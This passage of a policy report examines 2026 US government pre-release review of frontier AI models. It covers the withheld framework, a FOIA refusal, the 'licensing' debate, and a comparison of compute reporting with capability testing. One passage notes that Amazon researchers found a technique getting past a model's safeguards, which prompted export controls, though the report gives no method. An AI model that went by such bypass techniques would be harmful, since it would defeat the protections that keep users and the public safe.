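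OpenAI complied, giving about 20 companies access on 26 June and sharing their names with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

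Both episodes came before the framework existed. They show how the administration treated very capable models that summer, but not how the framework works.

### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. The official told Axios that their being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor pointed out on the day of the first industry briefing that companies outside the discussions had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for publication, and notes that the preview had largely left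 out open-source developers.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

| Record | Length | Date |
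|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that applies only to classified information. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later or the official spoke imprecisely.

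The 28 messages are the best public evidence of what the government does in practice. According to the index, officials drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. It therefore seems that companies propose customers and the government approves them. The messages continued until at least mid-September, long after the GPT-5.6 preview, so the arrangement was not a one-off for OpenAI.

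Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November, and there is no sign that the government has published the framework since. It is also unclear whether a developer in the framework may share an unreleased model with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) pointed out in October in *The Many Open Questions*. Anthropic had let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable before launch.

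### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on the left and right have called the arrangements a licensing system. Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, what happened to Anthropic is a standing threat to any developer that declines a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

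A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach" of working with industry. The order's disclaimer supports these statements, at least formally.

"Licensing" is an accurate term for Fable and Mythos, because from 12 to 30 June Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to either model. This requirement went against the spirit of the order more than its text. Conner calls it a "stark contradiction" of the order, but the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and Commerce acted under export control law.

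GPT-5.6 is a harder case. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was legally bound to agree, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. But the request to limit the launch came about two weeks after Commerce had shown that it could take a competitor's product off the market, so OpenAI could hardly have treated it as an ordinary request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news".

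The government's control over which customers get early access is better documented than any control over public release. If it can refuse a customer on a company's list, it decides who may use the model during the preview. Whether it can also keep a model in preview indefinitely probably depends on the unpublished framework, or on its willingness to use export controls again.

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Conner also thinks that a President may need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both mainly object that no law sets the standard for such restrictions, requires officials to give reasons or provides for an appeal.

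### The two schemes compared

| | The 2023 order and proposed reporting rule | The 2026 arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Hacking ability, on a classified test |
| Timing | Before training, while the run is still a plan | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Legal authority | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The order names no statute; export control law for the June action |
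| Compulsion | Companies had to answer questions but could release what they liked | Taking part is voluntary, but Commerce can restrict a model |
| Who decides | Commerce sets the number and the company counts | The director of the NSA |
| What the public can see | The threshold and the proposed rule, but not the answers | The order, but not the threshold, the framework or the partners |

In 2024, opponents of Biden's scheme accused Commerce of trying to "gatekeep" new technology. The word fits the 2026 arrangements much better, because under them Anthropic lost the use of its best models for 18 days. Under Biden's scheme, a company that refused to answer under section 705 risked prosecution but could keep selling its model.

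The voluntary framework probably needs no special legal authority, because agencies can invite companies to cooperate. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wrote for Protect Democracy that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". That criticism is too strong if the framework is only an invitation, but it would be a serious objection if officials tried to enforce the framework's terms. The only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority is the draft order from May, which it will not release.

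Both schemes keep companies' information from the public, and Commerce never published its 2024 questionnaire. Under the earlier scheme, any developer could compare its planned training compute with 10^26, whereas a developer in 2026 has to ask the government whether its model is covered and cannot check the answer against a published standard. The public also sees less of the testing than it did, because officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

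### What a compute report and a capability test reveal

Suppose a company decides on 10 March to train a large model, trains it from 1 August to 20 November, and plans to give it to trusted partners on 10 December. Under BIS's proposed reporting rule, officials would have heard about the run by 15 April. Under the 2026 framework, the access period would begin no earlier than 10 November, ten days before training ends. The company could ask earlier whether the model will be covered, but it doesn't have to.

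Those seven months matter most for security, because a spy could copy a model's weights during training, before its release. Biden's order required companies to report how they protected both the training process and the finished weights. Testing a model's hacking ability doesn't give officials that information, or show them who owns the largest clusters and what companies intend to train next.

A capability test can show whether a model is dangerous. From a report of 2 × 10^26 training operations, officials can learn that a model is large, but not whether it can break into a bank's computer systems. The red-team results that companies reported under Biden's scheme were hard to compare, whereas the NSA can test every model it receives in the same way.

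Testing also works for models trained with less computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's statement of 4 December, so the 2023 order's threshold would not have covered them, however well they could hack. A capability threshold would cover any model that could hack well enough, provided that the developer submitted it for testing.

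The 2026 test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition. Biden's interim list of subjects for testing, by contrast, began with biological weapons. CAISI or another agency may test for such dangers under its separate agreements, but the order does not require it.

A test can miss problems even in the area it covers. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Amazon's researchers found the technique that led to the export controls. Test results depend on how hard the testers try and which methods they think of, while a count of operations does not change when someone discovers a new way to prompt the model.

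The 2026 framework also depends on a model being released. If a company trains a powerful model only for its own research, the 30-day period before release never begins. Biden's order would have required the company to report that model if training took more than 10^26 operations. If it took fewer, officials might not have learned of the model under either scheme.
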